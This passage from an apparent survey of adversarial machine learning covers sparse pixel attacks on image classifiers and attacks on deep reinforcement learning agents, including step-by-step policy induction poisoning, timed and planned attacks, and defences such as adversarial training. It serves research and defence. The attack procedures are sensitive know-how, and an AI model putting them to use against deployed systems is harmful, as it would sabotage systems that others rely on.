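| CIFAR-10, nine trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT and sTRADES | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

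The ranking of pixels to add is weak everywhere. On the networks trained with sparse-PGD, it tends to favour the wrong pixels, which explains why sparse-PGD does so badly against them. On two robust ImageNet networks, adding even a pixel ranked in the top 0.1% raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, whereas the linear estimate was a drop of 0.07 to 0.08. The pixels with the largest gradients were also those where the network was least linear.

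The sign of the gradient is a better guide to a new pixel's colour than the ranking is to its position, though still not a good one. It picks the best colour two to three times as often as chance on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, less often on ImageNet, and no more often than chance on the two networks trained with sparse-PGD. Choosing a colour is easier because it requires only three signs, whereas choosing a position requires comparing the estimates for over 1,000 pixels, each with its own error.

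Choosing which changed pixel to remove is often easier too, especially on ImageNet, because the attack only has to compare estimates for the $k$ pixels it has already changed.

### Gradient-guided random search

The paper's attack, GRS, uses the gradient only to suggest changes and lets the true loss decide which to keep. It works as follows:

1. Start with $k$ random pixels in random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
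2. Score every unchanged pixel by the improvement the gradient predicts if that pixel takes its best extreme colour. Score every changed pixel by its predicted contribution to the attack.
3. Draw some pixels to add, with a mild preference for high scores, and an equal number to remove, with a stronger preference for low ones.
4. Give each added pixel the extreme colour that the sign of the gradient indicates.
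5. Compute the new margin and gradient. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous set.
6. Don't propose the same pixels again until the attack has accepted another swap.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 6 until the network makes a mistake or the attack reaches its iteration limit. As in Sparse-RS, it swaps fewer pixels at a time as it proceeds.

A temperature $T$ controls how strongly step 3 favors pixels with high scores. The attack rescales the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the rescaled score. $T$ is 4 for pixels to add and 1 for pixels to remove. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is therefore only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one when adding, but 55 times as likely when removing. The temperature is higher for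 pixels to add because their ranking is less reliable. When the researchers used $T = 1$ for these pixels too, the attack became clearly weaker on both ImageNet networks they tried.

Without step 6, the search would waste steps repeatedly proposing the same few high-scoring pixels, because the gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a swap.

### Results and weak cases

The main evaluation covered 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of them. It was stronger by a statistically significant margin on eight. The table shows robust accuracy for some of these settings, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. For sparse-PGD, it lists the stronger version for each setting.

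| Network | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
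| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, against ℓ∞ attacks (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS also takes less computation than sparse-AutoAttack. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image and sparse-AutoAttack up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack when each of them ran on every image.

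The older methods were further behind GRS. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified and PGD₀ left 15% to 30%, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS. The comparison disadvantages σ-zero, which is designed to minimise the number of changed colour values rather than to succeed within 20 pixels. On ImageNet, σ-zero matched GRS on two of the five networks.

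In the main evaluation, GRS clearly lost to sparse-AutoAttack only on Sehwag's network with ℓ2 training, where GRS left 6.4% of images correctly classified and sparse-AutoAttack left 4.7%. GRS was also significantly weaker on the ordinary ImageNet network at $k = 100$, and at $k = 50$ in one of three runs with different random starts. It can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker has no access to gradients. It also doesn't find every adversarial example within the limit. On the XCiT network, GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together reduced accuracy to 23.4%, three points lower than GRS alone.

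The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which mattered. Accepting every proposal raised the share of images that withstood the attack by 9 to 29 points. On the sTRADES network, that share rose from 58% to 87%, higher than under sparse-PGD. Removing any other part had a smaller effect. In a version with slightly different settings, choosing new pixels' colours at random weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and ignoring both rankings weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3.

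This is good evidence that sparse-PGD fails on these networks because it accepts every step. The distortion of gradient steps caused by returning to $k$ pixels, which is Zhong and Liu's explanation, may also contribute, but an attack that checks the loss can overcome the problem while keeping the ℓ0 limit.

On the sTRADES network, GRS did 3.4 points better than Sparse-RS, and removing any of the parts that use the gradient made GRS weaker. This remains unexplained, since every measurement of single changes on that network suggests that the gradient is useless or misleading.

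### What the measurements mean for JSMA

JSMA always adds the pair of pixels with the highest score, without checking whether the attack has improved, and never removes a pixel. It therefore depends entirely on the ranking of pixels to add, which was the least reliable use of the gradient on most of the networks in the 2026 measurements. This may explain many of the unnecessary pixels that Carlini and Wagner found in JSMA's perturbations. Their own attack ranks the pixels to remove, which is much more reliable on ImageNet. But it also recalculates all the remaining changes after each removal, so the better ranking can't be the only reason for its success.

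*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not test JSMA. The most similar attack it tests is GreedyPixel, a 2025 method that ranks the pixels once, by their gradients at the original image, and then sets them one at a time in that order. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ten changed pixels allowed, GreedyPixel left 37% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 0.1% without using gradients. JSMA should do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes the ranking after every change.

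JSMA's 97% success rate on MNIST is consistent with these measurements. That network had no defence, and the attack could change up to 112 of 784 pixels, so it could succeed despite many poor choices. The measurements also come from images on which hundreds of search steps had already failed, so the easy improvements were probably gone. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-based proposals succeeded 3 to 11 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only 2 to 5 times as often before step 1,000. A ranking like JSMA's is therefore most useful at the start of an attack and becomes less reliable as the pixel limit tightens or the network becomes more robust.

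## 2017: both attacks are turned on reinforcement learning

Early in 2017, two groups used these attacks against agents that play video games. In January, Behzadan and Munir used FGSM and JSMA against an agent learning to play Pong (*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, 2017). In February, Huang and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, tested FGSM more broadly, on four Atari games.

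Researchers judge these attacks mainly by the agent's score over a whole game because a wrong move, unlike a misclassified photograph, changes what the agent sees afterwards.

### States, actions and Q-values

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and gets a reward $r$. In Pong, the state comes from the picture on the screen and the actions move a paddle. The reward is 1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. In the Atari version, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final score, which is the sum of the rewards, lies between −21 and 21.

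The policy, $\pi$, is the function that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now counts as 0.61 of a point today.

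The Q-value $Q(s, a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew the exact Q-values could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. A deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, estimates them with a convolutional network much like an image classifier. The network takes the last four game frames in greyscale, because a single frame doesn't show which way objects are moving, and outputs one estimated Q-value per action.

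Nobody can supply the correct Q-values as labels, so the network learns from the relation between one state and the next. After the agent has taken action $a$ and reached state $s'$, training moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a')$$

where $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the same network. Training refreshes this copy only at intervals, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. If nobody has just scored and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.50, the target is 0.495, and an estimate of 0.45 rises towards it.

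The agent also stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, since successive frames are too similar to learn from in order. It acts mostly at random early in training to explore the game, then takes fewer random actions as training goes on.

### From classes to actions

With the network in this form, an attack on a classifier needs few changes to work on an agent:

| Attack on a classifier | Attack on an agent |
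|---|---|
| image | state (the stacked frames) |
| class | action |
| logits | Q-values, or a policy network's own action scores |
| correct label | the action the agent prefers on the unchanged frames |
| share of images misclassified | fall in the average score |

The fourth row replaces a fact with an assumption, namely that the trained agent plays well. With its preferred action $a^*$ as the label, FGSM raises the loss

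$$J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

The fast gradient sign method works directly on a policy that outputs probabilities, but a DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value. A small change to the frames normally doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) makes the same point about a classifier that outputs only "airplane" instead of a probability for each class.

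Huang and colleagues therefore apply softmax to the Q-values, at a temperature of 1, and compute the loss from the resulting probabilities. Only the attacker uses softmax, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a DQN playing Pong gives these Q-values for one state:

| Action | Q-value | Softmax | Derivative of the loss | Q-value after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
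| up | 0.50 | 0.361 | −0.639 | 0.46 |
| stay | 0.45 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.47 |
| down | 0.30 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.30 |

The agent prefers "up", so the loss is −log 0.361, or 1.02. Its derivative with respect to each Q-value is the softmax probability, minus 1 for the preferred action, exactly as for a classifier's logits. Backpropagation carries these three numbers to the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} = -0.639\,\frac{\partial Q_{\text{up}}}{\partial x_j} + 0.343\,\frac{\partial Q_{\text{stay}}}{\partial x_j} + 0.296\,\frac{\partial Q_{\text{down}}}{\partial x_j}$$

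FGSM moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of this sum, which tends to lower the Q-value for "up" and raise the other two. In the last column, it has lowered "up" by 0.04 and raised "stay" by 0.02. The softmax probability of "up" fell only from 0.361 to 0.349, but the agent now stays where it is. Half the change would have left "up" ahead, at 0.48 against 0.46, and had no effect on the game.

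JSMA needs even less adaptation. It uses the Jacobian of the Q-values instead of that of the logits and changes pixels until a chosen action has the highest Q-value.

### Attacking a DQN in Pong

Behzadan and Munir wrote their own version of Pong in Python, with three actions and a modestly skilled computer opponent. Their DQN received the screen eight times a second, as stacks of four frames of 80 × 80 pixels. It took about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to reach a win rate of 51%. After two weeks of training, the win rate was above 80%.

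In the first experiment, they saved copies of the network at regular intervals during training. For each copy, they drew 100 states at random from the agent's stored experiences and tried to change the network's top-ranked action to a different one chosen at random. JSMA succeeded every time. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations. At that rate, it would fall 15 points over a normal training run of 1.5 million steps.

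Behzadan and Munir don't give a specific cause for this decline. The Q-values of good and bad moves may grow further apart as the agent learns, so that a step of fixed size reverses their order less often. JSMA can change more pixels when the first few aren't enough, which makes its perfect success rate less surprising.

They then trained a second DQN and showed it the same altered states. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected this network. This was an easy test because the second network had a similar design and had learned from the same stored games. The two networks differed mainly in their random starting weights and the order of their training samples.

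These experiments used single states, so they show that an attacker can change a DQN's preferred move but not how much this lowers its score in a game. Accounts differ on which paper first attacked a trained agent. Huang and colleagues describe their paper as the first to present adversarial examples to a trained agent, and the January paper as a study of interference with training. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, a survey of the field, count the January paper as the first report on trained agents too. The January paper attacked single states first, but Huang and colleagues were the first of the two to measure how such attacks affect a trained agent's score.

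### Teaching an agent to lose

The main experiment in the January paper was a policy induction attack, in which the attacker alters frames during training so that the agent learns to play the way the attacker wants. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, since the altered frames become training data.

The attacker can change pixels but not the score, and doesn't know the target's design or weights. Behzadan and Munir assume that the attacker knows the reward function and the format of the inputs, and has an estimate of how often the target refreshes its older copy $\hat Q$. The attack begins before the target has played at all:

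1. Train a DQN with the reward reversed, so that it learns to lose as many points as possible.
2. Set up a replica of the target, with random weights.

The remaining steps run alongside the target's training and repeat at every observation:

3. Record the current state, the target's action, the reward and the next state.
4. Look up which action the losing agent would take in that next state.
5. Use JSMA on the replica to alter the next state until the replica prefers this action.
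6. Train the replica on the altered state, so that it continues to learn from the same material as the target.
7. Show the altered state to the target.

At fixed intervals the attacker also refreshes the replica's own copy $\hat Q$, in time with the target's.

The replica serves the same purpose as the substitute model in Papernot's black-box attack, and the method depends on adversarial examples transferring from the replica to the target. If the altered state also fools the target, it harms the target's learning in two ways. The target takes a losing action and stores the result as experience. It also computes its training target $y$ from the highest Q-value in a state that doesn't match the real game. The attack should grow stronger as the target learns, because the target makes fewer random moves and more often chooses actions by its manipulated Q-values.

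The attacked agent's reward fell below that of an unattacked agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) reports that the two agents' rewards diverged at 12 epochs. Their 2018 survey adds that the attack took nearly as many training steps to bring the agent to a policy that always lost as an agent normally needs to reach its best play.

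However, the rewards come from games in which the attack was still running. An agent that had learned nothing wrong would also lose if it received misleading frames at every step. To test whether the agent had learned the wrong policy, Behzadan and Munir would have had to stop the attack and let it play on unaltered frames. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker without the target's weights can keep a learning agent from winning, but it is weaker evidence that the agent acquired the attacker's policy.

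Time is another constraint. At eight observations a second, the attacker has 125 milliseconds to alter each state, unless the attacker can predict states in advance or delay them. A stack of four 80 × 80 frames has 25,600 values, which form about 328 million pairs, a thousand times as many as an MNIST digit has. An attacker using JSMA's original pair search would have to score every pair in every round.

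Behzadan and Munir suggested a defense but didn't test it. The attack relies on random moves becoming rarer, so an agent that explored more whenever its results got worse would follow the induced preference less often.

### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training. They trained agents on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) for each game. TRPO and A3C both train a policy that outputs action probabilities. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy. A3C collects experience from many copies of the game at once and trains a second output to estimate how good each state is.

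All the agents used the same type of network, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, so differences between them should come from the training. For each game and algorithm, the team trained five agents from different random starts and kept up to three that scored at least 80% of the best result. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one agent qualified. Every reported score is an average over ten rollouts, or runs of the agent in the game.

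The attacker computed a new perturbation for every state, using FGSM or its ℓ2 or ℓ1 version from the 2014 section. All three attacks lowered the scores in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, the agent lost at least half its score under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one example from Pong, the ball is approaching and the DQN's best move is down. According to a caption in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, the agent does nothing after the ℓ∞ attack. It misses the ball and loses the point.

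The DQN agents were the easiest to fool, especially with the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A later study of five Atari games, described in Behzadan and Munir's survey, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C. Part of the reason may be how the agents turn scores into moves. In the worked example, the attack barely changed the softmax probabilities but still changed the DQN's move. An agent that sampled its moves from the same probabilities would have gone up only slightly less often. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation. With one to three agents per case, the ranking of the algorithms is also less certain than the finding that all of them are vulnerable.

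### A false ball

At the same $\varepsilon$, the ℓ1 version reduced the agent's performance the most. In Huang and colleagues' example, the agent should move up to meet the ball, but the attack adds a second ball lower down, and the agent moves down.

The budget explains how this is possible. The network's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ can move each of them by 0.001, for a total change of

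$$28{,}224 \times 0.001 \approx 28.2$$

The ℓ1 attack can distribute the same total change across the pixels in any way. It can turn about 28 values from black to white, or seven in each of the four frames if divided evenly, and more if they start out grey. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels at this resolution, so the attacker can easily add a second ball.

Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by 0.001 times the sum of all 28,224 absolute derivatives, which is 28.2 times their average. The ℓ1 attack raises it by roughly the sum of the 28 largest, or 28 times their average. The ℓ1 attack's advantage is therefore about the ratio of the average of the 28 largest to the average of them all. This ratio should be high in a game where the network's choice depends on a few small objects in front of a plain background.

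So the ℓ1 attack's lead follows partly from the way Huang and colleagues matched the limits. The three limits allow very different changes to a single value at $\varepsilon = 0.001$:

| Limit | Size of the limit | Largest possible change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 per value | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | length of 0.168 | 0.168 |
| ℓ1 | total of 28.2 | 1 (black to white) |

Turning 28 values from black to white gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 5.3, 31 times the limit for the ℓ2 attack. A viewer would also notice a second ball but not a change of 0.001. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the ℓ1 version only where the attack doesn't have to stay hidden.

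The false ball also may not qualify as an adversarial example as defined here, because a person must be able to read the altered input correctly, and someone who saw only that state might not know which ball was real either. An ℓ1 attack with the same budget can avoid this problem if the 28 values are scattered over the screen, because they then look like specks of dirt, which a human player would ignore.

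### Attacks without the agent's weights

Adversarial examples were less certain to transfer between agents than between classifiers. Two classifiers usually learn from the same images, but an agent gathers its own training data by playing. Agents trained for the same game may therefore encounter different situations and rely on different features.

Huang and colleagues tested two attackers who could use the game but didn't have the target's weights. One knew the training algorithm and its settings, and trained another agent the same way. The other didn't know the algorithm and used an agent trained with a different one. Papernot's substitute-model attack has to query the target, but these attackers didn't, because they could train their own agents on the game.

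The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the target. Perturbations computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm did less harm than those computed on the target itself, and those from an agent trained with a different algorithm did the least. Even the weakest of these lowered the score substantially in most games, particularly at larger $\varepsilon$.

The ℓ1 attack, by contrast, worked nearly as well across algorithms as it did with full access to the target, for most combinations of game and algorithm. A false ball in the image would explain this, since any agent that has learned to follow the ball should react to it, whatever its weights. If so, the result reveals less about hidden weaknesses in the networks, because it may show only that all the agents respond to the same objects.

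*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) provides more recent evidence from simulated robot arms. It tests policies that learned by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, and uses a single perturbation for all frames. On one task, a simple imitation policy succeeded 64% of the time under random noise, 7% under a perturbation made on the policy itself, and 4% under one made on a more complex type of policy. A perturbation made on the simple policy barely affected the complex one, whose success rate fell from 96% to 93%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may therefore have to try several surrogates.

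### Changes too small to store

Huang and colleagues point out that at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the altered frames look identical to the originals when converted to 8-bit images. They mention this to show how small the change is, but it also limits who could carry out the attack. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. If the program stores the altered frame as whole numbers, rounding removes the change and the agent receives the original. The attacker must therefore alter the frame inside the agent's software, after the pixels have been converted to decimal numbers, because changing the picture on the screen or in front of a camera would not be enough.

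Later experiments show that the weakness doesn't depend on such tiny changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues set the limit at exactly one grey level and used ten steps of PGD (*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, 2020). Tekgul and Marchal repeated the FGSM attack with slightly larger limits, on DQN and two other algorithms (*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2021). Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin tried limits well below one level (*Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*). The table gives their results for DQN agents.

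| Experiment | Limit in grey levels | Attack | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussenot and colleagues | 0.1 | gradient attacks on the latest frame | Space Invaders: more than halved |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | PGD, ten steps | Pong: 21 to −21; Freeway: 34 to 0 |
| Tekgul and Marchal | 2.6 | FGSM | Pong: 21 to −21; Freeway: 34 to 0 |

In Pong these agents went from winning every point to losing every point. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has no negative scores, so 0 is the worst possible result. Random noise of the same size did little harm in Tekgul and Marchal's tests, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size makes the agents fail.

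An 8-bit image can store a change of one full level. PGD can change some pixels by a fraction of a level, and Zhang and colleagues don't report rounding them, but the collapse is so complete that the attack could probably lose much of its strength to rounding and still work. Changes that people can't see and an ordinary image file can store are therefore very probably enough to ruin a standard DQN.

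### The agent's memory of past frames

The attacker has to be inside the software partly because of rounding and partly because FGSM computes a perturbation for the whole stack of four frames. The agent received three of those frames earlier and already holds them in memory, so applying the attack as Huang and colleagues did would require rewriting that memory at every step.

In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) consider this assumption too strong for a realistic attack. Tekgul and Marchal argue that an attacker with such access does not need adversarial examples, since overwriting the memory with anything would destroy the agent's play. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes changes to the agent's observations as more realistic than changes to its internal state.

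Rewriting can also push the perturbation past its limit. Each frame stays in the stack for four steps. If the program keeps the altered version and the attack changes it again at each step, the frame can end up as far as $4\varepsilon$ from the original.

The attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient for the newest frame only and leaving the older frames unchanged. The Space Invaders result in the table comes from this kind of attack, so the agent remains vulnerable even under the more realistic restriction that the attacker can alter only one frame at a time.

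Researchers also disagreed about whether attacks can run in real time. Hussenot and colleagues wrote that computing a new perturbation for every frame is generally not feasible while a game is running, although they later treated a one-step attack as fast enough to compare with their own. Tekgul and Marchal timed FGSM against a DQN playing Pong. It took 1.3 milliseconds per state, and the attacker had 16.3 milliseconds before the next frame, so one gradient step was quick enough on their hardware, at least for a network this small.

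Huang and colleagues suggest that such perturbations might also work on real objects, for example as paint on a road that confuses a self-driving car. Their experiments didn't test this, because their attack computed a new perturbation for every state and added it directly to the network's input, while paint would stay the same as the car moved.

### When the preferred action is wrong

The attack's label is correct only if the agent already plays well. An agent that has learned little may prefer a bad move, and FGSM would then push it away from its mistake. Huang and colleagues made this less likely by keeping only the best agents. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent plays well when they treat a DQN's highest-valued action as the correct label.

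Even well-trained agents often prefer a move that isn't the best. Hussenot and colleagues demonstrated this by using an attack to help a DQN play Space Invaders. Their perturbations pushed it towards a stronger agent's moves, and changes of about 1.5 grey levels raised its score almost to that agent's level. The policy induction attack avoids this problem by taking its target actions from an agent trained to lose instead of relying on the victim's own judgement.

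Even with a correct label, the attack may do little harm. Untargeted FGSM moves the agent away from its preferred action but doesn't control which action replaces it. In the worked example, the agent stays where it is instead of going up, which lowers its expected return by only 0.05, whereas going down would have lowered it by 0.20. Attacking every frame makes up for this through the number of attacks, but in many of those frames the ball is far away and any move would do, so later attackers began to select which frames to attack.

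## 2017 to 2026: attacks that use the sequence of decisions

An agent's wrong move does harm only if it lowers later rewards. The attack that Huang and colleagues took from image classification doesn't account for this. It perturbs every frame and doesn't control which wrong move the agent makes. From 2017 on, researchers designed attackers that choose when to act and which wrong move to cause. Later attackers plan many moves ahead.

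### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song (2017) worked at the same time as Huang and colleagues, but independently. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, they attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42 × 42 grey-scale frames. FGSM was effective at a limit of 0.001 per pixel. Random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 severely impaired it.

They then tried to attack less often, keeping the limit at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker with limited computing time can therefore still perturb every frame.

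Their third method used the agent's value function, A3C's estimate of how good each state is. The attacker perturbed a frame only if this estimate was above 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is about to score. This method used about 120 perturbations per game and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which used about 125. With the counts so close, the difference in damage must come from the timing.

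A high value doesn't always mean that the next move matters, because the agent may be winning whatever it does. Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues used a more direct measure in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

Their strategically timed attack perturbs a frame only if $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold. In the earlier Pong example, the probabilities were 0.361, 0.343 and 0.296, so $c(s)$ is 0.065 and the attacker would wait. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, $c(s)$ is 0.88 and the attacker would act. On Atari games, this attack lowered the reward as much as attacking every frame did, while perturbing about a quarter as many frames.

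### Choosing the wrong action

In the Pong example, going down would have harmed the agent more than staying still. Later in 2017, Anay Pattanaik and colleagues designed an attack to cause the more harmful mistake. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) summarise the attack in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* as raising the probability of the worst possible action.

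With $a_w$ for the action that has the lowest Q-value, the attacker lowers the loss

$$J = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$$

In the example, $a_w$ is "down", and the derivatives of this loss with respect to the three Q-values are 0.361 for "up", 0.343 for "stay" and −0.704 for "down". A step against the gradient therefore tends to lower the first two and raise the third. This is targeted FGSM, with the target chosen using the agent's Q-values. It needs a larger perturbation than the untargeted attack, because the Q-value for "down" starts 0.20 below that of the preferred action, while the Q-value for "stay" starts only 0.05 below.

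Lin and colleagues also introduced the enchanting attack, which plans several moves ahead to lead the agent into a particular state. A model predicts the frames that would follow from different actions, and a planning algorithm uses these predictions to find a sequence of actions that ends in the chosen state. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first of these actions, then plans again from wherever the agent ends up. The attack reached its chosen states more than 70% of the time. Unlike FGSM, it requires the attacker to be able to predict how the game will continue.

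### One pixel, or one frame in a hundred

These attacks still changed whole frames and used the agent's gradients. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed only a few pixels and used no gradients. Their attacker sends frames to the agent and reads its action probabilities, as in the one-pixel attack on classifiers, and a genetic algorithm searches for the pixels' positions and new values.

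The search needs a measure of success. Earlier attacks had maximised the distance between the action probabilities before and after the change, but Qu and colleagues point out that a large distance doesn't guarantee a different action. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perturbation that changes them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 moves them by a total of 0.6 and only makes the agent surer of its choice. Another that changes them to 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09 moves them by 0.32 and changes the action. Qu and colleagues therefore maximise

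$$\tilde D = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(j \mid s + \delta) - \pi(o \mid s + \delta)$$

where $o$ is the agent's original choice. The first perturbation scores −0.85 and the second 0.01. Any positive score means success if the agent always takes its most probable action.

The attacker chooses which frames to perturb using the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across actions. The experiments covered agents from four training algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing a single pixel per frame, about 0.01% of the input, clearly lowered the scores of all four agents. The DQN agent also failed when the attacker perturbed only about 1% of the frames.

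### The state-adversarial decision process

All these methods use rules of thumb to decide what will hurt the agent in the long run. In 2020 Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined the problem exactly. Their state-adversarial decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a set $B(s)$ for every true state $s$. This set contains the states that the attacker may show the agent instead, such as all frames within an ℓ∞ limit of the real one. The agent chooses its action based on the false state $\hat s$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true one.

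If the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the lowest return that an attacker can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. This has the same form as the equation for an ordinary agent's best return, with a minimum in place of the maximum. A fixed policy doesn't learn or adapt, so for the attacker it is simply part of the environment. The attacker observes $s$, takes the "action" of showing $\hat s$, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the best attack is therefore itself a reinforcement learning problem, and any algorithm that trains agents can also train attackers.

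For example, suppose the attacker can cause one of two wrong moves. The first immediately loses the agent one point. The second loses nothing but takes the agent to the edge of a cliff, where another wrong move would lose it ten points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second move is worth 9.9 points to an attacker who can attack again at the next step. The agent's Q-values don't reflect this, because they estimate the return if the agent plays well from the next step on. An attack that relies on them, like Pattanaik's, would cause the first move.

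An attacker on Atari would have to learn to output 28,224 pixel values at each step, which is difficult because there are so many possible choices. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two attack designs. In SA-RL, the attacker learns to generate the whole false state. In PA-AD, it learns only which action would hurt the agent most in the long run, and a targeted FGSM step then computes a perturbation intended to cause that action. The PA-AD attacker therefore has far less to learn when the task has only a few possible actions.

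Yanchao Sun and colleagues, who designed PA-AD, compared such attackers in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an undefended agent had an average return of 3,167. Random noise lowered it to 2,101, and a gradient attack designed only to change the agent's action as much as possible lowered it to 1,410. SA-RL lowered it to 636 and PA-AD to 160. A developer who tested this agent only with the gradient attack would have believed that it kept almost half its return in the worst case, although PA-AD could reduce the return by about 95%.

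### Training agents to resist

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\; \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The penalty is small only if the agent behaves almost the same way in every false state the attacker could show it. Under certain conditions, this difference also limits how much an attacker can reduce the agent's return. The weakness of the penalty is that it treats all states alike, although changing the action matters much more in some of them.

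Adversarial training is the other main approach. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on frames with random noise or FGSM perturbations, and the retrained agents resisted FGSM better, even at limits well above or below the one used in training. But they tested only FGSM and acknowledged that stronger attacks might still work. When they mapped the actions chosen for inputs near a single frame, the retrained agents' choices changed even more erratically than the original's. This suggests that part of the improvement may have been gradient masking, as happened with classifiers.

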